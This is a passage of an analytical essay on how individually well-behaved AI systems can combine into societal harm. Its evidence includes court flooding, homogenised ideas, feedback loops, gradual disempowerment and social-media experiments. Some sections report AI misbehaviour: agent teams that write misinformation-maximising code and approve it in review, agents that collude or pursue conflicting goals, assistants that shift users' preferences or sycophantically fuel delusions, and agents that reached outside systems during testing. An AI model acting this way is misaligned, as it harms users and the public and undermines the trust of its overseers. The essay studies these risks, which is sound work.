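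However, developers do not have to train directly on those ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a rating model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it select the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Selecting from more answers did not change the share of disempowering ones much. On those prompts, the rating model lacked most of the preference for disempowering answers that raw user approval would suggest, but it did little to favour other answers over them.

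## How acceptable individual uses combine into harm to society

If developers removed every sycophantic answer and every shared error, each conversation might serve its user well. Many such conversations together could still harm society. For example, AI-written appeals could clog a court and AI-written stories could make literature monotonous, even though no single appeal or story would do so. These harms can grow faster than use, so a beneficial system can become harmful as more people use it.

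### When effort no longer limits demand

Writing an appeal, a records request or a comment on a proposed law takes time, which keeps the number of submissions within what officials can read. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) argues that AI removes this limit. The paper assumes that AI systems do what their users intend and share human values, so officials could be overwhelmed without any model misbehaving. Agencies often have a legal duty to process whatever arrives. Even without AI, activists who flooded local offices with records requests after the 2020 US election forced Maricopa County, Arizona, to divert staff from running elections.

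Their main example is one citizen who generates thousands of comments, which many people would consider an abuse. It is harder to object when thousands of citizens each send one reasonable appeal, but together those appeals can delay everyone's. Suppose an office can decide 1,000 appeals a month and receives 950. If chatbots raise the number by 5%, to about 998, the office still keeps up. If they raise it by 20%, to 1,140, the backlog grows by 140 a month, and after a year a new appeal waits about seven weeks.

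Something like this may already be happening. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched 12 countries for surges in demand that officials or reputable outside sources had attributed to AI, and found 84 cases among 2,288 candidate services. In 87% of the cases, language models helped people produce legally sophisticated text cheaply. In 90%, submissions became more complex, and sometimes more numerous as well. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate. Their method cannot establish that AI caused any of the surges, and some began before ChatGPT existed.

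The US federal courts provide the most detailed example. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) finds that the share of civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, in which someone appears without a lawyer rose from a long-run average of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. Another study, *The New Pro Se*, finds a similar rise. By the second quarter of 2025, these cases produced 158% more docket entries (such as motions, responses and orders) per court in their first 180 days than before capable chatbots appeared. The courts cannot hire more judges to keep up, because only Congress can add federal judges.

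Shah and Levy do not claim to have isolated AI's effect. They rely on the earlier stability of the share and on the pattern of the rise, which is concentrated in cases that mainly require a well-structured story, such as consumer credit disputes, and absent from patent and securities cases. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* replies that people in debt also have consumer credit disputes and cannot afford lawyers. It adds that filings began rising in 2021, and that Shah and Levy's data show the share growing from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, which would weaken their argument from the earlier stability.

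The response also questions the reliability of the software that Shah and Levy used to detect AI-generated text in 18% of complaints from early 2026. But that software flagged only one of 800 complaints written before chatbots were available, so false positives can hardly account for most of the 18%. AI is probably adding to the courts' workload, although nobody has measured how much of the increase is due to it.

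The increase in filings may or may not be a loss overall, because someone with a valid claim and no money for a lawyer gets a hearing, while other litigants may wait longer. Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that people without lawyers still very rarely win. Georgetown Law says they now lose slightly less often and settle slightly more often. The difficulty of filing used to keep out good claims as well as bad ones, so a fee that made filing harder again would shorten the queue partly by excluding people whom chatbots had helped.

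Effort can also carry information. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online labour platform that gave some workers a tool to help them write cover letters tailored to the job. Once everyone could see that tailoring had become easy, employers could learn less about an applicant from a tailored letter. The correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 52%, and employers relied more on work histories. The tool improved each letter but made letters less useful for choosing among applicants. Able newcomers with no work history may lose the most.

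### When good answers are too alike

In an experiment Doshi and Hauser published in 2024, readers rated short stories more highly when the writers had received ideas from a language model. But those stories were also more alike than stories written without such help, so the benefit to each writer came with less variety for readers of the whole collection.

Preference training gives a developer little reason to notice this loss of variety. A rater compares a few answers to one prompt and cannot see that a million other people received much the same advice. The training objective therefore omits variety across users, even when raters judge each answer perfectly.

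Padmakumar and He, cited by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, found that language models can imitate many styles but that their ideas vary less than people's do. Newer reasoning models may narrow the range further. Developers train them partly on problems whose answers a program can check, and Yue and colleagues (2025), cited in the same work, report that this makes reasoning more consistent but reduces the diversity of valid approaches. But a less diverse model does not necessarily make a society's ideas less diverse, because people add their own material and reject suggestions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has good population-level evidence on how widespread use affects public argument.

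When AI leads many people to the same approach, the harm depends on whether society needs many good answers or one exceptional one. Suppose 100 research groups are looking for a vaccine, and each has an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%. If AI raises each group's chance to 8% but steers them all towards the same five approaches, so that groups with the same approach succeed or fail together, the expected number of successful groups rises from 5 to 8, but the chance of getting any vaccine falls to 34%. If the 100 groups were households planning their budgets, society would want the higher average and could ignore the lack of variety.

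Competition might correct some of this, since companies selling models for scientific research have a reason to make them explore. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues agree, but expect little such pressure in government communications, legal compliance and everyday conversation, where institutions and users often prefer consistent, uncontroversial wording. They also describe a seemingly opposite danger, that assistants will adapt to each user and harden existing disagreements. A model can do both, by giving similar default answers to people who express no view and agreeing with each person who does. They say it is hard to predict which effect will dominate.

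### When a system changes the evidence about itself

Police departments have used software to predict where crime will occur. Großmann describes a study by Ensign and colleagues (2018) of how such software can create a runaway feedback loop. Officers observe more crime where the software sends them, the software learns from their reports, and it sends even more officers to the same place.

This can happen even if every report is accurate. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and one patrol records five crimes a day wherever it goes. The department starts with 11 recorded crimes in the first district and 10 in the second, and each day it sends the patrol to the district with more on record. After 30 days the first district has 161 recorded crimes and the second still has 10. Each day's decision looks reasonable given the records, and the growing gap makes the earlier decisions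 look right.

The department could break this loop by occasionally sending the patrol to the second district and comparing crimes per day of patrol in the two districts. A person following the same rule by hand would make the same mistake, but software makes it easier to apply one rule across a whole city for years without anyone reconsidering it.

A system can also change the preferences by which people judge it. Großmann calls this performative target shift and cites Carroll and colleagues (2024), who write about alignment when preferences change and AI can influence them. In one of his examples, regular contact with AI systems may gradually make people more willing to let them act independently.

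Suppose someone values writing her own letters at 6 and having an assistant write them at 4. After a year of using the assistant, she values writing them herself at 3 and having the assistant write them at 7. Handing over the letters left her 2 points worse off by her original preferences but 4 points better off by her new ones. A satisfaction survey after the year would record a success. If the developer then trained the next version on her approval, it would be treating the assistant's influence on her preferences as evidence that the assistant served her well.

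A change of this kind isn't necessarily harmful. Schools change what pupils enjoy, and many adults are grateful for it. To call the change a harm, we need a reason to trust her earlier preferences more than her later ones, such as evidence that the assistant kept her from finding out what she would have liked about writing. Without such a reason, the measured effect on her welfare depends on whether we use her earlier or later preferences.

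Assistants that remember their users may strengthen this feedback. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research in which models that had inferred a user's political orientation kept adapting to it, even changing how they framed unrelated topics. The user's beliefs then influence the evidence she sees, which in turn influences her beliefs. Because the conversations are private, people who disagree, such as neighbours or journalists, have less chance to challenge what she is told.

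### When agents divide up the work

An agent is an AI system that can use tools and act with some independence, and companies increasingly run agents in teams. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared such teams with single agents built on the same model. Five of the eight researchers worked at Anthropic, and the main experiments used its Claude models.

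Shen and colleagues set 12 tasks in which a good business result conflicted with ethical behaviour. In ten, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. They based these on cases in which US regulators had punished companies, such as a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending. In the other two, a team of programming agents built a news recommendation system that could gain views by promoting misinformation, and a policy for treating patients with possible sepsis that could cut costs at the risk of missing cases.

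A language model graded the consultancy's proposals for business value and for adherence to principles taken from Claude's published constitution. For the software, the researchers measured views, misinformation, costs and missed sepsis cases directly. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams got better business results on average but did worse on the ethical measures. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the seven-point ethics scale for proposals, partly because they refused more tasks. Among proposals that accepted the task, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, though their ratings agreed only moderately with the model's.

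Transcripts suggested two causes. Managers divided the work into narrow pieces, and agents preparing financial projections or searching the web rarely considered the ethics of the whole proposal. An agent that did object could be left out of later emails. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote code that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to review it. The colleague approved the code despite having developed a more balanced method. Shen and colleagues found that adding reviewers alone did not close the gap.

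A newer model sometimes did. The table shows how much higher single agents scored than teams on ethics, with each score rescaled to a range of 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 improved single agents and teams equally, so the gap between them stayed the same. But teams of Opus 4.5 agents scored about 0.07 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent. A team can therefore be less aligned than its members would be alone and still behave better than the system it replaces.

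The OpenAI models in the study showed no consistent gap between working alone and working in a team. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both settings, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the teams' communication procedures. Shen and colleagues also deliberately built a conflict between profit and ethics into the tasks, and they do not estimate how often companies give agents such work. Teams can lose ethical constraints that single agents keep, but this depends on the model and the task.

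### Gradual disempowerment

The effects described so far could appear while people still do most of the work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if AI replaced human labour and judgment almost everywhere. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power, and that this could end in human extinction.

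They start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well now. People maintain this partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible cause matters more, which is that these systems need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Because companies need workers and customers, they have reasons to keep both reasonably content even if their leaders aren't especially kind.

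If AI systems did the work better and more cheaply, those reasons would weaken. Companies that insisted on human workers would lose business to rivals that used AI. People who expected AI to take over an occupation would stop training for it, which would make AI even more necessary. Wages would fall as a share of income. Unless governments redistributed far more than they do now, people's purchasing power would also fall, and with it their influence over what gets produced.

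States and cultures depend on people in similar ways. A government has less reason to keep its citizens productive and represented if its taxes come from AI profits rather than from their work. AI could also replace people as artists and even as companions, and give governments much more influence over what citizens believe.

Each of these changes could make the others harder to resist. Voters might want laws that protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of their profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. If they succeeded, they would have more profit to spend. Changes in culture could make people more willing to hand decisions to AI, and divided or distracted citizens would find it harder to organize against companies or the state.

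People can lose influence over the economy even as they grow richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and households direct 70 of them through their spending. If AI raises output to 1,000 and households direct 140, they can buy twice as much, but the share of output they direct has fallen from 70% to 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and consider it an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall. They use the term absolute disempowerment for cases where people cannot meet basic needs, for example because AI operations outbid them for land and energy.

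Kulveit and colleagues answer several objections. They argue that technology has usually made people better off because growing economies continued to need people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved into others, but AI might compete with them in nearly all cognitive work. They agree that governments have treated people terribly even while depending on them, but argue that this dependence limited the mistreatment, since systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. They also doubt that people would notice the problem and coordinate against it, because strong economic growth could hide it and pressures in one part of society would undermine resistance in another.

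These replies are better reasons to avoid complacency than evidence of what will happen. People who are needed less might plausibly be served less, but they might also keep votes, property and legal rights after their labour had lost its value. Retired people, for example, do little paid work but have considerable influence in many democracies. They are only a partial counterexample, because workers pay for many of their pensions and expect to retire as well. No country has yet tried to maintain democratic control when almost nobody's work was needed, so there is little evidence for a confident forecast either way.

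### Whether alignment carries over to groups

Großmann concludes from cases like these that alignment does not compose. Aligning each model can make deployment safe only if that alignment holds when models interact. Some researchers respond by proposing a separate standard of alignment for groups. Großmann agrees that this is useful but thinks they concede his point by proposing it, because a separate standard would be unnecessary if alignment carried over from the members. The same problem arises when a well-aligned group interacts with other groups and institutions and faces changing incentives.

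His evidence includes the study by Shen and colleagues and several others from 2026. De Marzo and colleagues count an agent as aligned when it follows its own default opinion, and find that conformity can push a whole population to the opposite opinion. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and let them communicate privately. Some then pursued conflicting goals and made the group perform worse, although agents that discussed collusion did not always collude. Bajaj and colleagues changed only the order in which agents interacted and got substantially different decisions.

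Großmann notes that these studies define alignment in different ways and that none established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The agents may therefore have had flaws that were harmless when they worked alone but became harmful in a group, in which case minimal alignment would still be part of the cause. The gap nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 on two kinds of task, which fits that explanation.

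Even without these experiments, a simple example shows that aligned members do not guarantee a good collective result. Suppose two fire crews both want to save as many lives as possible but cannot communicate. There are two fires, and both crews go to the larger one. People die in the smaller fire even though neither crew has bad values or makes an unreasonable choice. The crews needed a radio to prevent this, and better intentions would not have helped. Großmann's argument requires only that good results are not guaranteed, and the example does not show that bad results are common.

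In another of his examples, a small group of hackers encounters an unfamiliar kind of software and is about to give up. An AI system explains the architecture, helps interpret some logs and adapts a piece of code, all of which would be appropriate help for a legitimate engineer. Each answer is harmless on its own, but over time they make the break-in possible. A model with information about the group's purpose could refuse, but someone who sees only the individual requests may be unable to discover that purpose.

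Safety research outside alignment also supports distinguishing the safety of a part from the safety of the whole system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) observes that a more reliable component can make a system more harmful, as when more accurate classification makes automated surveillance more effective. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that, with few exceptions, one can't judge whether a model is safe without specifying how and where people use it.

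### What better alignment would change

A minimally aligned system can contribute to a harm without its minimal alignment being the cause. To tell whether it is, one has to compare the system with a better-aligned one in the same use. If chatbots that served every litigant well would overload a court just as much, then minimal alignment does not explain the overload, and improving alignment would not be enough to prevent it.

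A defender of the claim could reply that a truly well-aligned system would also take the court into account. This is reasonable if "well aligned" means socially aligned, but a target that includes every collective effect would make alignment sufficient by definition. Even with the right target, which the fire crews already had, a system would still need to know what millions of other people and systems were about to do.

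Better alignment would probably help most with teams of agents. Moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 removed about 91% of the ethics gap in the consultancy and 95% in the sepsis task, but none of it in the news task. Developers can also train agents to pass on ethical constraints when they delegate work and to take a colleague's objection seriously. Whoever designs the team still has to decide who can stop a project and make sure objections reach them.

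Training AI systems to give varied answers would do more to prevent a loss of variety than training them to satisfy each user more accurately, because each user may get exactly the answer she wants and still get the same answer as everyone else. A developer can measure variety across conversations and reward it, since one company sees a large share of them. This would sometimes mean giving a user her second-best suggestion for a benefit she may never notice.

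The remedy for feedback depends on what the system changes. In the policing example, better sampling of the two districts would stop the loop, but giving the prediction program better values would not if it still used the same records. When an assistant changes its users' preferences, developers could at least stop rewarding it for doing so. To go further, they would have to decide which changes people should welcome, and people disagree about that.

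Better alignment with users could further burden institutions that are already overloaded. An assistant that explains people's rights clearly and writes persuasive appeals will encourage more people to file. A socially aligned assistant could keep submissions short and discourage hopeless ones, which would help with the 4,000-page letters, but it could hardly turn away someone with a good case just because the court was busy.

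Gradual disempowerment may also happen faster if AI systems are better aligned. Employers and governments hesitate to give important work to a system that misleads them or ignores instructions. As AI becomes more trustworthy, they have less reason to keep people in those jobs, and the people they replace lose some bargaining power.

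## How early such harms can be foreseen or detected

People can prevent a harm they foresee and limit one they notice while it is small. The view that AI's harms are hard to foresee and emerge gradually combines three claims. Forecasts are poor, so people don't know in advance which harms to prevent. Effects accumulate slowly, so people have time to respond. Measurement lags, so people may learn of an effect only long after it began.

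Slow accumulation of harm is reassuring only if the harm can be measured as it builds up. A harm that builds up over ten years but takes fifteen to measure will have done its full damage before anyone can show that it exists. Poor forecasts and late measurements are part of the case against inevitable harm, but they also make premise 4, that nothing offsets or corrects the damage in time, more likely to be true.

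### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time they know, businesses and habits have developed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

This dilemma applies even to software. A developer can replace a chatbot's model overnight, but people who have adapted to the chatbot cannot change back that quickly. Suppose a school stops teaching pupils to write essays because chatbots do it well, then finds ten years later that its pupils cannot construct an argument. The developer could make the chatbot refuse to write essays the next day, but the school would still need teachers who know how to teach writing, and some of them would have retired.

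A company may also abandon an easy remedy that it already has. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) describes 63 emergency changes that Meta made to Facebook's news feed around the 2020 US election to make untrustworthy news less visible. Untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24%, although the changes may not explain the whole drop. Meta later withdrew these safeguards, and some employees say it did so to increase growth. If they are right, the obstacle was commercial, since Meta knew about the problem and could easily reduce it.

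### How large a harm can escape detection

Suppose a serious condition strikes 10 in 100,000 people a year, and using a chatbot raises the risk by 5%, to 10.5 in 100,000. Among 1.2 billion users, that means 6,000 extra cases a year. To detect the increase, researchers could compare users with similar people who do not use the chatbot. By convention, they would want a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the chatbot has no effect (5% significance) and detects the real effect 80% of the time (80% power). The number of people they need in each group is approximately

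*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ is 0.0001, *p*₂ is 0.000105, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance and power. The answer is about 64 million people in each group, followed for a year.

The study has to be this large because the number of cases varies by chance. With 64 million people in each group, researchers would expect 6,400 cases among non-users and 6,720 among users. The gap of 320 is about 2.8 times its standard deviation, which is enough to detect the effect about 80% of the time. With a million people in each group, they would expect 100 and 105 cases and would detect the effect only about 6% of the time, barely above the test's 5% false-alarm rate.

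| Yearly cases per 100,000 non-users | Increase in risk | Extra cases among 1.2 billion users | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 6,000 | 64 million |
| 10 | 50% | 60,000 | 780,000 |
| 10 | 100% | 120,000 | 240,000 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 600,000 | 640,000 |

Researchers would need far fewer people if they started with patients. If half the population used the chatbot, researchers could compare chatbot use among about 26,000 people who had the condition and as many who did not. But people who choose to use a chatbot differ from those who don't in age, income, loneliness and other ways, and any one of these could produce a 5% difference in risk.

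If everyone uses the chatbot, no unexposed group remains, so researchers can only compare one year with another. A population of 1.2 billion would have about 120,000 cases in a normal year, give or take about 350 by chance. An extra 6,000 cases would therefore be obvious, but their cause would be unclear, since a recession, an epidemic or a new way of diagnosing the condition could have the same effect. If people took up the chatbot evenly over five years, cases would rise by only 1,200 a year, which would look even more like an ordinary trend.

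Some harms can be detected without such comparisons. A single transcript can show a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, and a developer can act on it without knowing how many suicides the chatbot causes. The limits of detection matter most for effects that are not visible in any single conversation.

### Facebook's arrival at colleges

Engagement-ranked social media feeds provide the longest record of a minimally aligned system at global scale. Platforms choose posts largely by predicting what users will view, click or watch. As in the recommendation model, this objective omits much of what users value. However, some studies of these platforms test the effect of removing the platform, others the effect of removing its ranking, and others the effect of changing the ranking.

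Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, then spread college by college before admitting the general public in September 2006, so for a while some students had access while similar students at other colleges did not. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates of Facebook's arrival at 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national student health survey. They compared changes in mental health at colleges as Facebook arrived with changes over the same period at colleges where access stayed the same. This rules out fixed differences between colleges and trends that affected all students equally as explanations, but it assumes that mental health at both groups of colleges would otherwise have changed in parallel.

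Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to 2 more students in every 100 with depression, on top of the 25 in 100 who had it before. The effect was strongest among the students most susceptible to mental illness and grew with longer exposure. It was also stronger among students who lived off campus or had less money, which suggests that comparing themselves with their classmates harmed them.

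The survey covered only college students and relied on self-reports. Braghieri and colleagues found gross harm, in the sense used earlier. They stress that their results do not show that social media makes people worse off overall, because they did not count benefits such as staying in touch with distant friends.

### What happens when people leave

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had a randomly chosen group deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. These people reported greater well-being and became less politically polarized, but they knew less about the news. They spent more time socializing with family and friends and watching television alone.

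Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the others $25 to stay off for one. Those who left Facebook for longer improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

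These effects are small. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in a review the study cites improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it that way. The experiment therefore mainly compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps and cannot show how people would feel if everyone put their phones away.

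Allcott and colleagues also compared their experimental results with those from standard non-experimental methods, which relate people's social media use to their mood, and found that the results differed in unpredictable directions. They also point out that Facebook had no news feed when it first reached colleges. The harm that Braghieri and colleagues measured therefore cannot have come from engagement ranking, and better alignment of the ranking would not have prevented it.

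### What happens when the feed changes

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of feed ranking in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent less time on the platforms but showed no significant change in polarization or political knowledge. A companion experiment with 23,000 Facebook users removed reshared posts from some people's feeds. This did not change polarization either, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

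The experiments on engagement ranking do not rule out that it polarizes people, partly because they were short. Three of them found effects on affective polarization, meaning hostility towards the opposing party, of less than 0.03 standard deviations. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* compares this with a national increase of 1.1 and concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media contributed substantially, although it gives other reasons to doubt that it did. If feeds had caused a fifth of the increase, or 0.22, at a steady rate over ten years, six weeks with a different feed might reverse about 0.0025, which no experiment of this kind could detect.

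A second reason is that Meta's 63 emergency changes took effect during the experiment by Guess and colleagues and altered the algorithmic feed, which they were comparing with a chronological one. They found that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the temporary changes may explain a considerable part of this difference. Their objection applies most directly to what users saw, and it is less clear how much the changes affected the results on polarization.

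The third reason is that switching off an algorithmic feed may not reverse its effects. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*) randomly assigned 4,965 users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among people who had previously used the algorithm, switching it off did not change these views.

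X's algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. An experiment that only turns a ranking off could therefore miss a lasting effect, which may explain the earlier null results. The effect of switching the algorithm on was estimated from about 1,200 people who had avoided X's default setting, and others might react differently. A conservative shift is also not something nearly everyone would call a harm, and neither switch significantly affected affective polarization.

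Changing how a social media feed ranks posts can affect polarization. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024). A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. Moving these posts down warmed people's feelings towards the other party by 2.11 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and showing people more of them cooled those feelings by 2.48 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect to about three years of the national trend in affective polarization.

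Neither change significantly affected how much people used X. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. Optimizing for engagement may therefore spread hostility mainly by promoting political posts in general.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months from September 2024. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another inserted news from credible outlets. Among 9,386 users, the five together reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of that change, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties fell by about 1.5 degrees. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being or news knowledge. People spent slightly less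 time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and they reported somewhat worse experiences.

### Where the studies conflict, and how late they came

The findings on polarization conflict partly because of precision. Stray and colleagues found a reduction within the 0.03 that was treated as little or no effect in the 2020 experiments, although the studies measured polarization somewhat differently. The interventions also differed. A chronological feed still contains hostile posts from the accounts a person follows, so it may reduce polarization less than a ranking designed to reduce hostility.

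Leaving Facebook made people slightly happier, but neither Stray and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found that changing the feed made them happier. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Facebook's effect on well-being may come partly from the platform as a whole, including the comparisons with classmates that students made before it had a feed.

Most of these experiments also changed the feeds of only scattered individuals. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for all users, because people would then have a reason to write different posts. The college study captured effects on whole communities and found a larger change in mental health, but it examined an early version of Facebook.

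The following table counts years from Facebook's launch in 2004, or from 2016, when Twitter introduced its feed algorithm.

| Study | When the events or experiment took place | Published | Years after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, leaving Facebook | 2018 | 2020 | 16 |
| Braghieri and colleagues | 2004–2006 | 2022 | 18 |
| Guess and colleagues | 2020 | 2023 | 19 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 2024 | 2024 | 8 (X) |
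| Allcott and colleagues, leaving Facebook or Instagram | 2020 | 2025 | 21 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 2023 | 2026 | 10 (X) |
| Stray and colleagues | 2024–2025 | 2026 | 22 (Facebook), 10 (X) |

Allcott and colleagues list experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The oldest dates from 2016, 12 years after Facebook's launch. Publication adds to the delay. Papers from the 2020 election experiments were still appearing in December 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The study of emotional state followed in April 2025. By then Facebook and Instagram had reduced the political content in their feeds, so the results described earlier versions of those systems.

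More than two decades of evidence points to small average harms to well-being and some influence on political attitudes, but it does not settle whether engagement-ranked feeds have made society worse off overall.

### What people feared from language models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. No catastrophe followed the full release, and the delay cannot explain this because anyone could download the model from then on.

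The fear in 2019 that machine-written text would overwhelm institutions was partly right, but it was wrong about GPT-2 and probably about who would cause the problem. Among the best-documented strains so far are the long legal submissions that courts and agencies now receive, often from people with a legitimate grievance.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, listed 21 risks, including discrimination, toxic language, poorer performance for some social groups and deliberate misuse. Several were already familiar, and the paper describes its risks as "established and anticipated", so it would be misleading to count every one that later occurred as a successful prediction.

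A list like this helps developers decide what to test, but it is hard to score as a forecast. Scoring it would require a probability, a size and a deadline for each harm. Suppose one forecaster lists 21 harms and six occur, while another lists three and two occur. The first forecaster anticipated more of the harms that occurred but also raised more false alarms, and without probabilities nobody can say whose judgment was better.

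Before the 2024 elections, many people expected AI-generated disinformation to do serious damage. A World Economic Forum survey that January ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, partly because of AI. Some attempts did occur. That month, for example, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary.

The available counts do not show the predicted surge in AI-generated election misinformation. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 uses of AI in elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Neither count measures effects on votes, and fact-checkers cannot count a fake they fail to recognize. An effect of a few hundred votes in a close race could easily have gone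 unnoticed, though that would still be much smaller than the upheaval people had feared. The counts also provide little evidence about elections in which campaigns use more capable systems.

### What people foresaw only in outline

The idea that people might become attached to a chatbot is about as old as chatbots. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist largely by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In 1976 he wrote that even brief use could induce delusional thinking in normal people, meaning they could come to believe the program understood them. Weidinger and colleagues also warned that people might trust a humanlike conversational agent too much.

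A developer in 2022 could not have learned from any of this how many users would become emotionally dependent, which of them would suffer, or whether companionship would help more people than it harmed. Researchers have at least begun to measure these effects sooner than they did for Facebook. In 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, a team from MIT and OpenAI published a four-week experiment with about 1,000 people. Those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

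The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard came closer to a specific prediction in a 2023 editorial. He suggested that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis, partly because talking to one can feel so much like talking to a real person even though the user knows it is not. Two years later, news organizations reported a series of such cases. Published rates of risky conversations do not show how many of these delusions would have developed anyway. Østergaard had identified the kind of harm and the people at risk, but he gave less weight to sycophantic agreement, which later research on Claude found to be the most common mechanism.

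In 2026, AI agents gained access to outside organizations' systems while being tested. Safety researchers had long discussed this kind of event in general terms but had not predicted when or how it would happen.

Looking back for successful forecasts can make foresight seem better than it was. Thousands of people have made predictions about AI, so after a harm occurs, it is usually possible to find someone who predicted it. In 2023 a developer would have had to pick out Østergaard's warning from many others without knowing which ones would prove right.

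### Why unforeseen harm can still be inevitable

Individual harms can be hard to foresee even when it is nearly certain that some harm will occur. Suppose a widely used system could damage society in 1,000 different ways, each with an independent 1% chance of happening. The chance that at least one will happen is more than 99.99%, but anyone who predicts a particular one will be wrong 99% of the time. A record of failed predictions therefore does not show that harm is avoidable.

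As with chatbot failures, the chance that at least one harm occurs is lower if the harms share a cause than if they are independent, and here it could be as low as 1%. Knowing little about a system doesn't show how many harms are possible or whether they are independent. People also fail to foresee benefits, and a system with an unforeseeable harm may have a larger unforeseeable benefit.

Poor foresight counts heavily against specific predictions, such as that chatbots will decide an election by a certain year or cause a certain number of psychoses. Someone who makes such a prediction needs evidence about the particular mechanism, because the general fact that objectives are incomplete supports many other predictions equally well. Someone who predicts only that "something" will go wrong doesn't need this evidence, but must say how large the harm will be and by when. Otherwise, no number of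 years without a disaster could count against the prediction.

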